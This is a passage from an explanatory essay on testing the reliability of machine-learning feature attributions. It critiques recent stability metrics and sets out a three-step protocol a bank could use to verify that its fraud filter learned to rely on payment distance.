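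Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that such benchmarks can only partly validate a method, because they can't cover everything that happens in real data. They are better at ruling methods out. A bank could build a similar test by adding an artificial suppressor to its own payment data, training a copy of the filter, and checking whether the chosen score assigns importance to the suppressor.

### Stability across models and methods

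Many evaluations instead measure whether explanations stay the same. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that such results mean little unless researchers specify the explanation method. They cite a survey in which 84% of practitioners had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

Their evidence comes from fine-tuning three image networks to recognise lung diseases in chest X-rays. They trained only the final part of each network for the first ten epochs, then let more layers change. They used two related methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, to mark the important region of each image. They compared the attributions after epoch 8 with those after epoch 19, using 2,430 images that all three networks had classified correctly both times. The main measure was overlap, the area the two regions share divided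 by the total area they cover. They also computed the correlation between the full attribution maps.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Elangovan and Ting describe a complete reversal between the two methods, but only the top two networks change places when ranked by overlap. The correlations support their case better than their own argument does. With LayerCAM, ranking the networks by correlation gives the exact reverse of ranking them by overlap, so stability also depends on the measure of similarity. Large regions can also have high overlap by chance. Two unrelated regions that each cover seven-eighths of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.78.

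They consider the objection that different methods measure different things and so should be expected to disagree. They accept this in part and conclude that researchers should report at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. This is a sensible precaution against choosing the method that gives the most convenient result, but agreement between methods isn't evidence that they are right. Permutation importance, LIME and SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor in the spending example, so a bank that relied on their agreement would be confident in a wrong conclusion about its customers.

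Low stability is ambiguous too. All three networks became more accurate between the two epochs, so some of the change in their attributions may have reflected real changes in the networks. *Signal or noise?* reports an average correlation of 0.52 between attributions for heart-recording classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. It considers this a weakness of the methods because it assumes that models with the same function should get the same attributions. But the classifiers were similar only in accuracy, and equally accurate models can rely on different features.

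The effect of random sampling within a method is easier to isolate, because the model stays fixed. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each explainer 50 times on the same case and measured how much the distributions of the features' scores overlapped. They then counted how many of the top ranks were separated clearly enough to be reliable. With a random forest, SHAP had at least as many reliable ranks as LIME in 74% of cases on heart-disease data and in 96% or more on three other datasets. SHAP got a perfect score on two of the datasets because it gave practically the same values every time, but a method that was wrong in the same way every time would be equally reproducible.

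### Why a constant ranking looks perfectly reliable

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an index that compares attributions under small changes to the inputs, the features or the model. For two versions of a model, it is

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{1}{1+\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the two attribution vectors for the same input. When the genuine purchase updated the fraud filter, the attributions for that payment went from $(1.0,0.4)$ to $(0.358,0.240)$. The Euclidean distance between them is 0.66, so the index is 0.60. With this distance, the index depends on units. If the bank expressed the same attributions in hundredths, the distance would be 66 and the index 0.015.

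An explainer that always returns the same numbers gets a perfect index of 1, because the distance between any two versions is zero. Sengupta and colleagues confirmed this in a related test that compared explanations at consecutive time steps. They also used each method's scores to choose features, then measured how much of the variation in the outcome a simple model could explain with those features. The constant explainer scored 1.00 for reliability, but its features explained none of the variation. Multiplying gradients by inputs scored 0.21, and its features explained 87%.

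They conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient, but for an adaptive model it is not necessary either. If an update moves the two-distance filter from weights of $(0.7,0.3)$ to $(0.3,0.7)$, its error stays the same and its predictions change little, but its reliance on the two distances reverses. An accurate attribution has to change too, and the index would penalise that change.

Sengupta and colleagues' results for successive versions of a model also call for caution. On two of three datasets, random attributions had less drift than SHAP, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or permutation importance. On the third, SHAP's drift was −0.29, which is impossible for a distance and would put the index above 1. Their own method had zero drift everywhere, but they state that this is true by construction, so it isn't evidence that the method is good.

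### A protocol for one claim

Suppose a bank wants to claim that its filter has learned to rely on distance. This means that the current snapshot relies on distance and that training on the bank's labelled payments produced that reliance. To answer the separate question of whether distance is a sign of fraud, the bank would need the refitting scores.

Before running any test, the bank should choose a measure and the smallest effect that would matter. A suitable measure is the average squared change in the filter's output when the analyst shuffles distance among recent payments. It requires no labels, and for a linear filter and a standardised feature it equals $2w^2$. The payments should not be the ones that produced the ranking. The bank then runs three tests:

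1. **Alter distance in the current snapshot.** The analyst repeats the shuffling on several samples of payments to get a 95% interval. If the whole interval lies below the smallest effect that matters, the claim is false. The analyst also redraws distance given the other features. If only shuffling has an effect, the filter depends on distance only for unrealistic payments, and the bank should limit its claim to data faults.
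2. **Alter distance in the starting snapshot, using the same payments.** If the filter relied on distance just as much before training, the training didn't produce the reliance, and the claim is false.
3. **Replay the training with shuffled labels.** The analyst starts from the same snapshot, shuffles the labels among payments from the same week, and repeats the replay 19 times. If the real filter's score doesn't exceed all 19, noise in the training could have produced it. If labels have no relation to payments within a week, the real filter would beat all 19 replays only one time in 20.

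The one-feature learner from earlier shows how the results might look. Its feature is +1 or −1, the label noise has variance 1, and the step size is 0.01. In this example, the best weight is constant and equal to the current weight, and the bank has set 0.02 as the smallest effect that matters. The last column gives the share of shuffled replays expected, after long training, to score at least as high as the real filter.

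| Starting weight | Current weight | Starting score | Current score | Shuffled replays at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.180 | Under 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.029 | 9% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.005 | 48% |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.180 | Under 0.1% |

With a current weight of 0.30 and a starting weight of zero, the claim passes all three tests. If the current weight is 0.12, the filter relies on distance, but one or two of the 19 replays would probably match it, so the bank can't attribute the reliance to learning. If the current weight is 0.05, the effect is too small to matter, and the first test refutes the claim.

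The filter that started at 0.30 fails the second test, perhaps because the bank fine-tuned it from a model trained on other banks' payments. The shuffled replays show that the inherited weight would have decayed towards zero without informative labels, so the bank can still claim that its own payments sustained the filter's reliance on distance, but not that they created it.

If the bank retrains its filter from scratch every month, passing all three tests supports the claim only for the current filter. To extend the claim to next month's filter, the bank would have to repeat the first test on several separately trained filters. If it also wants to claim that distance matters more than amount, it needs the earlier test for unstable pairs.
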